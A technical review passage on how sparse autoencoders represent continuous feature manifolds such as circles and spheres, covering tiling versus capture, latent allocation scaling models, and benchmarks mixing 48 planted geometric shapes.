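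They placed a large number of features at equal spacing around a circle and trained a small network to store them, as in *Toy Models of Superposition*. For each input they drew an angle $\theta$ and a strength $m$. The feature at angle $\phi$ then had the value

$$x_\phi = \begin{cases} m\cos\left(\dfrac{\phi-\theta}{\ell}\right) & \text{if } |\phi-\theta| \le \ell\,\pi/2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

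The length scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two positions must be before the network has to distinguish them. As they varied $\ell$, Olah and Batson saw what they call "emergent discretization", in which the network represents a continuous circle in discrete units. They describe the results as extremely preliminary and suspect that the discretization at the smallest length scale may be an optimisation failure.

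*Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019), an earlier neuroscience paper, describes an objective whose best solution tiles a circle with overlapping regions, one per neuron. Each neuron's response follows a cosine of the angle, cut off at zero. A ReLU latent responds in almost the same way on a circle, because the dot product of its encoder vector with a point on the circle is a cosine, and the bias and the ReLU cut off the lower part.

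Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on planted manifolds, namely circles and higher-dimensional spheres, which neither of the works above did. They wanted to know whether a few continuous features could take up most of an autoencoder's latents.

### Four, eight and 24 latents

Autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents, trained on points on a circle, learned decoder vectors that spread out around the circle and sat closer together as their number grew. Four latents are enough for perfect reconstruction, because two pairs of opposite decoder vectors form a set of axes. Each axis needs two latents because activations can't be negative. The other 20 latents in the largest autoencoder must therefore lower the loss by reducing the sparsity penalty.

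Suppose $n$ decoder vectors of length 1 are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, so that neighbours are separated by an angle $\delta = 2\pi/n$. The cheapest exact reconstruction of a point uses the two decoder vectors on either side of it. If the point lies at an angle $\phi$ from the first and $\delta - \phi$ from the second, their activations must be

$$z_1 = \frac{\sin(\delta-\phi)}{\sin\delta}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{\sin\phi}{\sin\delta}$$

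and their sum is

$$z_1 + z_2 = \frac{\cos(\phi - \delta/2)}{\cos(\delta/2)}$$

The sum is 1 when the point coincides with a decoder vector and largest when it lies halfway between two. Averaging over all positions gives

$$\frac{1}{\delta}\int_0^\delta \frac{\cos(\phi-\delta/2)}{\cos(\delta/2)}\,d\phi = \frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

| Latents | Angle between neighbours | Average sum of activations |
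|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.273 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.055 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.006 |

More latents reduce the sparsity penalty because the two decoder vectors that reconstruct an input point closer to its direction, so less of their length goes into cancelling each other's sideways components. With $n$ latents, the penalty exceeds 1 by about $3.3/n^2$. Doubling the number of latents therefore removes three-quarters of the remaining excess, so the savings from adding more shrink quickly.

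The excess never reaches zero, so no finite number of latents is optimal. Dorrell shows that, in general, an ideal dictionary with enough latents assigns one to every ray, meaning every direction from the decoder bias in which data lie. A circle has infinitely many rays. If the data occupied only seven points on it, as the weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B roughly do, seven latents would reduce the sum to exactly 1 and an eighth would not reduce it further.

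All of this assumes that the encoder can compute the ideal activations. A ReLU encoder can do so exactly with four latents but not with more, because the ideal activation peaks sharply at the decoder vector, while a ReLU latent's activation on a circle has a rounded peak. With eight latents that each fire within 67.5° of their decoder vector, the reconstruction stays within about 5% of the correct radius after the best overall scaling, and the activations add up to about 1.15 on average. That is worse than the ideal 1.055 but still well below the 1.273 of the four-latent solution.

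Dorrell notes that ReLU encoders produce ideal codes only in special cases, such as when the decoder vectors are perpendicular. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves more broadly that an encoder with one linear map and one nonlinearity cannot recover every sparse code when the code has more entries than the input. The proof covers the worst case, so it can't be used to determine how large the error is on a circle. The example above suggests that this error is modest.

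### Hollow spheres

Michaud and colleagues then trained autoencoders on the surfaces of higher-dimensional spheres. Each training run contained only one sphere and lasted 12,000 steps of 2,048 points each. The penalty multiplied each activation by the length of its decoder vector.

The loss fell gradually as they added latents, and on the higher-dimensional spheres it was still falling at 10,000 latents, the largest number for which they describe the curves. They treat the loss with $n$ latents as proportional to $n^{-\beta}$ and summarise each curve by the exponent $\beta$. Between 100 and 10,000 latents, $\beta$ was roughly 0.05 for spheres in six to eight dimensions, so a hundredfold increase in latents lowered the loss by about a fifth.

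A sphere in seven dimensions can use so many more latents than a circle for two reasons. There is more to save, and the savings arrive more slowly. The solution with coordinate axes needs $2d$ latents in $d$ dimensions. For points on a sphere of radius 1, its average sum of activations is $d\,\mathbb{E}|x_1|$, where $x_1$ is one coordinate of a random point:

| Dimensions | Latents used as axes | Average sum of activations |
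|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 12 | 2.04 |
| 8 | 16 | 2.33 |

Infinitely fine tiling brings the sum down to 1 in every row, but the latents must then fill the surface of the sphere. If $n$ decoder vectors cover a surface with $d-1$ intrinsic dimensions, the distance between neighbours shrinks only as $n^{-1/(d-1)}$. Halving that distance takes twice as many latents on a circle and 64 times as many on a sphere in seven-dimensional space.

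Geometry also seems to affect how autoencoders scale in language models. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) relates the benefit of a wider autoencoder at each layer of Gemma 2 to the shape of that layer's activations.

### When the radius varies

A hollow sphere is a special case because every point on it has the same intensity. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah argues that a feature manifold in a linear representation should also have an intensity. A curve detector, for instance, might respond to a faint curve and a bold one at the same orientation. Each point on the manifold then becomes a ray, whose angle represents the meaning, such as the curve's orientation, while distance from the centre represents the intensity. Lowering the intensity contracts the whole manifold towards zero.

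Michaud and colleagues tested this case by drawing points whose distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2. This time the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, probably because the autoencoder had found the solution with coordinate axes. They saw the same plateau with both ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders. A later paper, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), calls such a solution "capture", meaning that a small fixed group of latents spans the manifold's subspace and represents all its points.

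The loss itself does not favor capture here. By Dorrell's argument, distance along a ray does not affect an ideal dictionary, because one latent can represent every point on the ray by firing more or less strongly. A ring of varying radius has the same rays as a circle, so an ideal dictionary would tile the ring as finely as the circle.

A likely but untested explanation is the shape of the region in which a latent fires. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025, *Projecting Assumptions*). On a hollow sphere, a half-space cuts off a cap, and moving the boundary outwards makes the cap as small as one likes. But the size of the cap that a given boundary cuts off depends on the sphere's radius.

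Take a latent whose encoder vector has length 1 and whose threshold is $\cos 45° \approx 0.71$:

| Distance from the centre | Where the latent fires | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Nowhere | 0 |
| 1 | Within 45° of its direction | 0.29 |
| 2 | Within 69° of its direction | 1.29 |

At half the radius, the latent does not activate anywhere on its tile. At twice the radius, it also activates on much of its neighbours' tiles, and its activation more than quadruples when it should only double. An autoencoder that tiled the ring this way would have large reconstruction errors at most radii.

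Only a threshold of zero avoids the problem. The latent then fires on exactly half of the directions at every radius, and its activation is proportional to the radius. But latents of this kind gain nothing from being numerous. Let a latent have decoder vector $w$ and activation $c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$, and average over a sphere of radius 1. Its average activation is $\tfrac{c}{2}\mathbb{E}|x_1|$. Its average contribution in the direction of the input is $\tfrac{c}{2}\mathbb{E}[x_1^2] = \tfrac{c}{2d}$. In an exact reconstruction the contributions of all latents add up to 1, so the activations must add up to

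$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|x_1|}{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[x_1^2]} = d\,\mathbb{E}|x_1|$$

This is the figure for coordinate axes, and it doesn't depend on the number or direction of the latents. Using different encoder and decoder vectors only makes it worse. So once an autoencoder has its $2d$ latents, additional ones with zero threshold bring no improvement, and additional ones with a positive threshold are wrong at most radii. That would produce a plateau just where Michaud and colleagues found one.

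TopK autoencoders would be a good test of the half-space explanation. Doubling an input doubles every value that enters the TopK step, so the same $k$ latents are selected. Hindupur and colleagues therefore describe TopK latents as separating inputs by angle. If the half-space explanation is right, a TopK autoencoder with a small $k$ should keep tiling when the radius varies, and the plateau is a property of one family of encoders. The prediction for BatchTopK is less clear, because it selects latents across the whole batch, so inputs with a large radius can activate more of them.

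Running a better encoder on the finished autoencoder seems unlikely to recover the tiles, because an autoencoder whose decoder vectors lie along the axes has none. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports a similar result on other data with known sparse codes. Replacing a trained encoder with an iterative solver still left the autoencoder worse than a method that had used such a solver throughout training. The main weakness was in the decoder vectors.

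A manifold may also have a low intrinsic dimension but bend through many dimensions of activation space. Michaud and colleagues call these bends ripples and are unsure how they would affect scaling. Ripples increase the sum of the activations when the latents lie along coordinate axes. Suppose a circle is embedded in 20 dimensions using ten frequencies of equal strength, so that a point at angle $\theta$ has coordinates proportional to $\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta$ and so on up to $10\theta$. With a pair of latents along each axis, the activations add up to about 4.0 on average, compared with 1.27 for the flat circle. Fine tiling would still bring the sum close to 1, and it would need far fewer latents than for a 20-dimensional sphere because the circle's intrinsic dimension is still 1. A rippled manifold might therefore favor tiling where a flat one doesn't, although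 a varying radius would still be a problem for the thresholds.

### Dividing latents between features

In an autoencoder with a fixed width, a manifold that can use 10,000 latents may get fewer because it competes with every other feature. To study this competition, Michaud and colleagues adapted a model that Brill developed in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) to explain why neural networks improve predictably with size. In Brill's model, the data fall into clusters of very unequal size, and a network divides its limited capacity among them. The largest cluster gets capacity first. As the network models it better, further improvements there become less valuable, and the next cluster starts to get capacity too.

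For autoencoders, features take the place of clusters and latents the place of capacity. Let feature $i$ be present on a share $p_i$ of inputs and receive $n_i$ latents, and let $L_i(n_i)$ be the lowest loss, including the sparsity penalty, that $n_i$ latents can achieve on it. The problem is to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $N$ is the width. Splitting the loss into one term per feature requires three assumptions:

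- Each latent fires only when one particular feature is present.
- Its decoder vector lies in that feature's subspace.
- The subspaces of different features are perpendicular.

Under the first assumption, every activation belongs to one feature, so the sparsity penalty splits into a separate term for each feature. Under the other two, errors on different features are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem the total squared error is the sum of the squared errors on each feature. The assumptions don't limit how often features occur together.

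Michaud and colleagues then assume two power laws. If features are ranked from most to least frequent, $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Every feature has the same loss curve, with $L(n)$ proportional to $n^{-\beta}$.

At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another cannot help, so one more latent must be worth the same everywhere. The value of another latent for feature $i$ is proportional to $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. Setting this equal to a constant gives

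$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

At some rank the allocation falls to about one latent, and rarer features get none. Call this rank $D$, since it is also the number of features the autoencoder learns. Then $n_i = (D/i)^\gamma$, and adding up the latents gives

$$N = D^\gamma \sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma}$$

Everything now depends on whether $\gamma$ is above or below 1. If it is below 1, the sum grows as $D^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, so $N \approx D/(1-\gamma)$ and the number of features grows in proportion to the width. If it is above 1, the sum approaches a constant however many features there are. In that case $N$ is proportional to $D^\gamma$, which gives

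$$D(N) \propto N^{1/\gamma} = N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

| | $\alpha < \beta$ | $\beta < \alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Features learned | Proportional to $N$ | Proportional to $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ |
| Loss | Proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$ | Proportional to $N^{-\beta}$ |
| Main use of extra latents | New features | Finer tiling of frequent features |

Michaud and colleagues call the second regime pathological because the share of latents that correspond to separate features shrinks towards zero as the autoencoder grows. A feature attracts more latents when its loss falls more slowly, because a small $\beta$ makes the gains diminish more slowly from one latent to the next. A frequent feature therefore continues to attract latents even after it has thousands.

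With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$ (the value for hollow spheres), the exponent is $1.05/1.5 = 0.7$, so an autoencoder 100 times wider learns $100^{0.7} \approx 25$ times as many features. The most frequent feature receives about a third of all latents, and the ten most frequent receive about 70%. In a simulation of the pathological regime, Michaud and colleagues found that 100 million latents covered only about 3 million features.

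Which features go missing? Suppose a sphere is present on 10% of inputs and its loss is exactly $n^{-0.05}$. Its ten-thousandth latent lowers the average loss by about

$$0.1 \times 0.05 \times 10{,}000^{-1.05} \approx 3\times10^{-7}$$

Suppose an ordinary one-dimensional feature has no latent yet, and its first would lower its loss by 1 whenever the feature is present. Giving the next latent to this feature is better than giving it to the sphere if the feature occurs more than about once in three million inputs. So at this point the sphere displaces only very rare features. These may still matter, since Olah suspects that most of a large model's features are extremely rare, such as features for individual coffee shops in San Francisco.

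The pathological regime also requires frequencies to fall steeply. In SynthSAEBench-16k, the target rates fall only roughly as the rank to the power $-0.7$. This corresponds to a negative $\alpha$, so replacing the benchmark's features with spheres would not produce the regime for any positive $\beta$.

### What the allocation depends on

The answer is sensitive to the loss curve at large $n$, where the hollow spheres are less worrying than an exponent of 0.05 suggests. The loss on a sphere of radius 1 cannot fall towards zero as a pure power law does, because reconstructing a point takes activations that add up to about 1, which leaves a sparsity penalty of about $\lambda$ however many latents there are. A more realistic curve is therefore a constant plus a shrinking term.

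The constant doesn't affect the best allocation, since extra latents can't reduce it, but it does flatten the measured slope of the total loss. The model depends on the exponent of the part that shrinks, which can be estimated roughly from the geometry. The excess activation grows with the square of the distance between neighbouring decoder vectors, and that distance shrinks as $n^{-1/(d-1)}$, so the excess should fall as $n^{-2/(d-1)}$. For a circle this gives the exponent of 2 found above.

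In seven dimensions it gives an exponent of 1/3. With $\alpha = 0.5$, making the autoencoder 100 times wider would then increase the number of features it finds about 60-fold instead of 25-fold. The regime is still pathological, but much more mildly. In four dimensions or fewer, the exponent is at least 2/3 and the regime is benign. These figures assume ideal codes, which ReLU encoders could fall short of. They also concern very fine tilings, whereas the measured curves stop at 10,000 latents. An autoencoder with 100 million latents that gave a third of them to one manifold would be far outside the range of the experiments.

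A varying radius changes the outcome more than any of this. If latents beyond the first $2d$ don't help with a manifold, no feature can take up a large share of the width, and the number of features learned again grows in proportion to $N$. Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument against manifolds causing pathological scaling in practice. The argument's strength depends on whether the plateau also occurs outside the designs they tested.

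The three assumptions behind the split loss are also strict. Perpendicular subspaces rule out superposition. A model with 2,304 dimensions, such as Gemma 2 2B, can hold at most 2,304 perpendicular features, or half as many if each is a circle. An allocation over millions of features can therefore be only approximately correct, and small errors from overlapping features could add up.

Absorption breaks the assumption that a latent's decoder vector lies in its own feature's subspace, even when all features are perpendicular. In the four-feature test, the decoder vector of the child's latent included the parent's direction as well as the child's. That latent also took over the reconstruction of the parent, so the parent's loss depended on a latent that the allocation model assigns to the child. The allocation model gives the best division of latents for an autoencoder that keeps features separate,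 but training can reach a lower loss by mixing them. Besides representing a new feature or tiling an existing one more finely, a spare latent can represent a combination of features, as chanind and Till found when they gave eight latents to four independent features.

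## Mixtures of 48 geometric shapes

Michaud and colleagues trained each autoencoder on a single circle or sphere, so it never had to separate one shape from another. In April 2026, Bhalla and colleagues mixed 48 shapes in the same data to learn when an autoencoder captures a shape and when it tiles the shape instead.

### The shapes

The benchmark has eight types of shape, each in six variants:

| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Embedding dimension | What varies |
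|---|---|---|---|
| Line segment | 1 | 1 | Length |
| Circle | 1 | 2 | Radius |
| Flat disk | 2 | 2 | Radius |
| Sphere | 2 | 3 | Radius |
| Helix | 1 | 3 | Pitch |
| Möbius strip | 2 | 3 | Width |
| Swiss roll (a rolled-up sheet) | 2 | 3 | Length and height of the sheet |
| Torus | 2 | 3 or 4 | Its two radii |

Bhalla and colleagues list an embedding dimension of 4 for the torus, but their formula seems to describe an ordinary ring-shaped surface, which needs only 3 dimensions.

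Each shape gets its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. To make one input, the experimenters pick four of the 48 shapes at random, choose a random point on each, and add up the points:

$$a = \sum_{i \in S} V_i\,\tilde\gamma_i(\theta_i) + \varepsilon, \qquad |S| = 4$$

Here $\tilde\gamma_i(\theta_i)$ is the chosen point in the shape's own coordinates, $V_i$ maps it into the 128-dimensional space without changing its length, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny amount of noise. The experimenters trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on 2 million inputs, using nine values of $k$ from 3 to 25.

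Before mixing the shapes, they shift each one so that its mean is zero and rescale it so that its root-mean-square length is 1. Without this step, a few large shapes would dominate the reconstruction error. A point at the outer edge of the largest Swiss roll has a squared length of about 200, compared with 0.25 for a point on the smallest circle, so an autoencoder could fail to reconstruct that circle with almost no increase in total error.

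Normalisation preserves angles and relative distances but removes differences in size. The six circles therefore differ only in orientation, as do the six disks, the six spheres and the six segments. This leaves at most 28 different shapes across the benchmark's 48 subspaces.

The 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total, or 120 if the torus needs only three, so they fit into the 128 available. Bhalla and colleagues say that superposition arises when the total exceeds the dimension of the space, so by their definition these data have none. The subspaces still overlap because their orientations are random, but a single linear map could separate all 48 contributions almost exactly, so a failure to separate the shapes can't be due to a shortage of dimensions.

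### Capture, shattering and dilution

Let $k_i$ be the embedding dimension of shape $i$. An autoencoder captures the shape to within $\epsilon$ if there is a fixed set $S^*$ of at most $k_i$ latents such that

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{j \in S^*} z_j(x)\,w_j \Big\rVert \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every point } x \text{ on the shape}$$

The same few latents must therefore reconstruct every point. The alternative, tiling, takes two forms. In shattering, the sets of latents that fire at different points hardly overlap, so each latent fires in its own region. In dilution, these sets overlap heavily, but no group of $k_i$ or fewer latents accounts for the whole shape.

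The definition of capture is too strict for these data. With 512 values to choose from, TopK almost always keeps positive ones, so a latent can add its decoder vector but not subtract it. If $k_i$ latents reconstructed a shape exactly, their activations would be the shape's coordinates along $k_i$ independent directions. The shape's mean is zero, so each coordinate must average zero, which is possible for non-negative activations only if they are all zero. An exact reconstruction therefore needs at least $k_i + 1$ latents. For example, a line segment needs two latents whose decoder vectors point in opposite directions.

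*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, recognises this limit and allows negative activations. In the original benchmark, a more reasonable standard for capture would allow a small fixed group of up to $2k_i$ latents, enough for a pair along each axis.

### When low error guarantees capture

Bhalla and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, good reconstruction implies capture. Define the coherence $\mu$ of an autoencoder as the largest absolute cosine between any two of its decoder vectors. The theorem assumes that some $k_i$ decoder vectors span exactly the shape's subspace and that

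$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k_i - 1}$$

If the autoencoder then reconstructs every point of the shape to within $\lambda$, an idealised encoder using the same decoder vectors captures the shape with an error proportional to $\lambda$. This encoder is orthogonal matching pursuit, a form of matching pursuit that can use negative strengths and, after picking each latent, refits the strengths of all the latents picked so far.

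For a circle, $k_i = 2$ and the bound is 1/3. To see where this comes from, write a point as $x = c_1 w_1 + c_2 w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ span the circle's plane and $|c_1| \ge |c_2|$. The overlap of $w_1$ with $x$ is at least

$$|c_1| - \mu|c_2| \ge (1-\mu)|c_1|$$

The overlap of any latent outside the pair is at most

$$\mu\big(|c_1| + |c_2|\big) \le 2\mu|c_1|$$

The encoder is therefore certain to pick $w_1$ or $w_2$ first if $2\mu < 1 - \mu$, which means $\mu < 1/3$. The remainder is still a combination of $w_1$ and $w_2$, so the second pick is also correct. With $k_i$ latents, the same argument requires $k_i\mu < 1 - (k_i - 1)\mu$, which gives the general bound. For a circle, the bound requires the lines along every pair of decoder vectors to be at least 70.5° apart. For the shapes that need three dimensions, the bound is 1/5.

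The theorem has little bearing on the autoencoders in the benchmark. It assumes that the right decoder vectors exist, so it doesn't show that training finds them. Its idealised encoder can also use negative strengths. With non-negative activations, a circle needs at least three decoder vectors in its plane. Among any three lines in a plane, two are at most 60° apart, so two of the decoder vectors have an absolute cosine of at least 1/2, which violates the bound of 1/3. A TopK autoencoder that represented the circle exactly with a small group of latents would therefore not meet the theorem's conditions.

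The theorem also considers one shape at a time, whereas each input in the benchmark contains four. The four shapes together occupy about 10 dimensions, so applying the same argument to the whole input would require a coherence below about 1/19, or 0.053. But no set of 512 vectors in 128 dimensions can have a coherence below about 0.077. The theorem therefore can't guarantee capture in a mixture, though capture remains possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

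A trained encoder has to compute its activations with one linear map and one selection step, and may choose different latents from the idealised encoder. Bhalla and colleagues discuss this gap but set it aside to isolate the quality of the decoder vectors. A stronger encoder would not necessarily improve recovery during training, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching pursuit exploited chance overlaps.

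### Measuring how a shape is represented

The main measure, restricted $R^2$, tests whether a few latents are enough to reconstruct one shape from the mixture. For shape $i$ it works as follows:

1. Run the autoencoder on a million new mixtures and keep those that contain the shape.
2. Choose the decoder vector that explains the most variance in the shape's true contribution. Remove the part of the contribution that lies along this vector, and repeat until $n$ latents are chosen.
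3. Set all other activations to zero and decode.
4. Calculate the variance explained, with the shape's true contribution in place of the whole input.

A value near 1 at $n = k_i$ would show capture. Bhalla and colleagues also tried values of $n$ from $k_i - 2$ to $k_i + 2$.

Support size is one of two further measures of how the latents divide up the shape. It is the number of latents that fire on at least 10% of the inputs containing the shape, after very weak activations are removed. The 10% threshold mostly excludes latents that belong to other shapes, because any other given shape is present in only 3/47 (6.4%) of those inputs.

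Spread measures how much of the shape a latent typically covers. Each latent in the support has an average distance between pairs of points where it fires. Spread is the median of these averages, divided by the average distance between pairs of points on the whole shape. It is near 0 if each latent fires only in a small cluster, and 1 if each fires equally everywhere.

Here are the values for three ideal ways to represent a circle, ignoring the other shapes:

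| Representation | Active at once | $R^2$ with all its latents | $R^2$ with two latents | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four latents on two axes | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| The same four, only the strongest active | 1 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Eight evenly spaced tiles | 1 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The measures rank these representations sensibly, but the four-latent solution scores only 0.50 despite reconstructing the circle perfectly. Two non-negative latents cannot score above 0.75 on a centred circle, so a value near 1 at $n = k_i$ is impossible. Allowing four latents may not help either. Once the procedure has chosen the latent pointing right, adding the one pointing left explains no more variance, because both lie on the same line. The procedure may therefore leave it out, even though it is needed to reconstruct half of the circle.

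Support size has the opposite weakness and can miss extreme tiling. If more than ten latents split a shape evenly and fired one at a time, each would fire on less than 10% of the shape's points, and the support size would be zero. The benchmark has about 11 latents per shape, so this could matter.

### What happens as k changes

Bhalla and colleagues report that restricted $R^2$ peaks near $k = 4$ and falls on both sides. The evidence for the fall at lower $k$ comes only from $k = 3$, the smallest value they tested.

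The paper describes three regimes as $k$ increases. At low $k$, different shapes share latents, and each shape is split across unrelated groups. At intermediate $k$, a compact set of latents spans each shape's subspace. At high $k$, many redundant latents fire at each point, so the support is large and individual latents become less specific.

The labels for these regimes don't quite match their definitions. Bhalla and colleagues call the low-$k$ regime shattering, which they define as giving each latent its own region of one shape, but sharing latents between shapes is a different failure. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post about the same work from Goodfire, where many of the researchers are based, places dilution "conceptually in between shattering and compact capture". In the benchmark, dilution appears at the highest values of $k$, beyond capture. The three terms are more useful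 as descriptions of how latents share a shape than as fixed stages in a sequence.

The benchmark could also test whether a varying radius stops tiling, as it seemed to in the single-sphere experiments. A circle and a disk both lie in a plane, but the disk's points vary in radius. If TopK selection by angle allows tiling at any radius, the two shapes should have similar scores at low $k$. Bhalla and colleagues plot results for individual shapes but do not discuss this comparison.

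### Grouping latents by when they fire

If a shape is spread over many latents, someone studying a real network needs to know which latents represent it. Comparing their decoder vectors may not help, since latents on different axes are perpendicular and latents on distant tiles can point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues group latents by their pattern of firing instead.

They record each latent as on ($s_j = 1$) or off ($s_j = -1$) and fit an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets:

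$$\log p(s) = \sum_j h_j s_j + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \text{constant}$$

The constant makes the probabilities of all firing patterns add up to 1. The term $h_j$ accounts for how often latent $j$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two latents once all the others are known. Suppose latent A tends to fire with B, and B with C, but A and C have no direct link. A and C will still fire together more often than they would by chance, but their coupling is zero because B explains the connection.

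Computing the exact probabilities for 512 latents would require a sum over $2^{512}$ patterns, so the experimenters fit the model by predicting each latent's state from all the others, with a penalty that removes weak couplings. They then use a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks to group the latents by the absolute size of their couplings. Finally, they check whether each group's activations vary mainly along a few directions, as a low-dimensional shape would require.

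The sign of a coupling indicates how two latents share a shape. The coupling is positive when they tend to fire together, as latents on different axes do, and negative when one tends to be off while the other is on, as with latents on separate tiles. The grouping uses absolute values because either sign is evidence that the latents belong together.

To summarise the signs within a group $G$, Bhalla and colleagues average them over all pairs:

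$$\rho(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}} \sum_{i<j \text{ in } G} \mathrm{sign}(J_{ij})$$

They then choose a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and define each regime by the size of the group and the value of $\rho$:

| Regime | Latents in the group | Average sign |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About $k_i$ | $\tau$ or more |
| Shattering | Many more than $k_i$ | $-\tau$ or less |
| Dilution | Many more than $k_i$ | Between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ |

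These signatures can also misclassify solutions when activations are non-negative. In the four-latent solution for a circle, the left and right latents never fire together, nor do the up and down latents. The other four pairs have positive couplings, so $\rho = (4-2)/6 = 1/3$. With a threshold of 0.5, this perfect solution would fail the test for capture. The two latents for a line segment never fire together, so $\rho = -1$, which is the signature of shattering.

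On the planted data, the coupling matrix separated into blocks that matched the shapes. Decoding through each group of latents recovered recognisable versions of all eight types, even outside the capture regime. Bhalla and colleagues present this result as plots, which show that the method can work but not its error rate.

The benchmark also leaves out a problem that the Ising model is meant to solve. In real data, two unrelated latents may fire together because their topics often appear together. Here the experimenters choose the four shapes uniformly at random, so any two shapes appear together slightly less often than if they were independent, because choosing one leaves only three places for the other 47. Simply counting joint firings might therefore also recover the groups. Adding correlations between shapes would test whether the Ising model can separate latents for the same shape from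 latents for different shapes that often appear together.

### How many latents must be active?

The reported peak at $k = 4$ is hard to reconcile with the dimensions of the shapes. The average embedding dimension of a shape is about 2.6, so reconstructing four shapes exactly from fixed groups of latents takes about 10 active latents. With $k = 4$, each active shape gets one latent on average, which is enough to tile the shape but not to capture a circle or a sphere.

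Four active latents would be enough for any one shape alone, but here all four shapes must share them. A general argument by Fel and colleagues also suggests tiling. When a limit applies to individual latents, each dimension of a shape counts towards the limit, so if the limit is tight, the best solution covers each shape with many latents, one per region.

The Ising couplings support the higher figure, since their blocks are clearest at $k$ of about 8 to 16, a range that includes 10. The blocks are weak at lower $k$, where different shapes share latents, and break into fragments at higher $k$.

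The two measures may peak for different reasons. When $k$ is well above 10, the autoencoder has many ways to reconstruct an input, and the loss does not favor those that keep the shapes in compact groups of latents. A shape's contribution may then spread over many latents, so that any $k_i$ of them account for less of it. At $k = 4$ it has less room to spread. Restricted $R^2$ could therefore be highest where the contribution is most concentrated, even if no group reconstructs the whole shape. In that case even the highest score could be low, as the worked values for the circle show.

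This explanation is untested. A direct test would count how many latents fire for each active shape at every $k$, and would choose the restricted latents by how much their actual activations improve the reconstruction. Until then, a $k$ of about 10 is more plausible than 4 as the setting for capture in these data. The match between $k = 4$ and the four active shapes does not establish a rule for choosing $k$.

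### Counting shapes instead of latents

Fel and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the number of active blocks of latents rather than the number of active latents. Their block-sparse featurizer keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest overall activation, and each latent in those blocks can take any positive or negative value. A block can then act as a coordinate system for a whole shape, so $k = 4$ is the natural setting when four shapes are active.

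They tested three versions on a harder mixture of 128 features in 128 dimensions, again with four active at once. Half were line segments and half were curved shapes or disks. Their embedding dimensions add up to about 237, so these data do have superposition. The score was again the share of a shape's variance that its matched latents reconstructed:

| Method | Average $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 0.53 |
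| Three block-sparse versions | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Least squares with the active subspaces known | 0.99 |

For the TopK autoencoder, Fel and colleagues used as many of the best-fitting latents as the shape has embedding dimensions. They report each method at its best setting, so the gap does not simply result from a poor choice of $k$. The appendix describes the TopK baseline as the same method with blocks of one latent, which also allows negative activations, so non-negativity cannot explain the gap either. The remaining difference is that the other versions select latents in blocks.

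Allowing negative values may still help. SMixAE, another method that groups latents, improved from 0.71 to 0.85 when Fel and colleagues allowed negative values and chose blocks separately for each input. They made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

The data closely match the assumptions of the block-sparse method, since every shape lies in a small flat subspace and a fixed number are active. The test shows that a suitable design can recover the planted shapes, so the TopK autoencoder's low score doesn't mean the information was missing. The features of a real network may not come in such blocks.

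### A hierarchy and a continuum in the same data

No published test appears to include both hierarchical and continuous features. The large benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has a hierarchy, but each feature has a single direction. In both mixtures of shapes, the active shapes are chosen at random, so no shape depends on another.

*Manifold-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), a research plan, proposes extending Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark to combine hierarchical and continuous features. In its example, a parent feature for time has a child for cyclical time, which has circles for the day of the week and the month. The circles can be active only when their parents are. The plan describes the generator and possible measures but gives no results.

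The proposed circles are also discrete, with 32 points on a typical circle and only seven for the days of the week. The plan treats each point as a feature with its own direction. An autoencoder could then give every point its own latent, after which extra latents would bring no gain. On a continuous circle, as in the single-circle experiments, finer tiling always brings some gain. A combined test would need to draw the angle from the whole circle.

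Such a test could show whether absorption and tiling make each other worse. Suppose a parent feature of strength 1 is present whenever a circle of radius 1 is, and its direction is perpendicular to the circle's plane. If the parent has its own latent and other latents finely tile the circle, the activations add up to about 2. If every tile's decoder vector also includes the parent's direction, one latent can reconstruct both, and the sum falls to about $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. An L1 penalty should therefore favor adding the parent's direction to every tile, and the parent's own latent would no longer fire anywhere on the circle.

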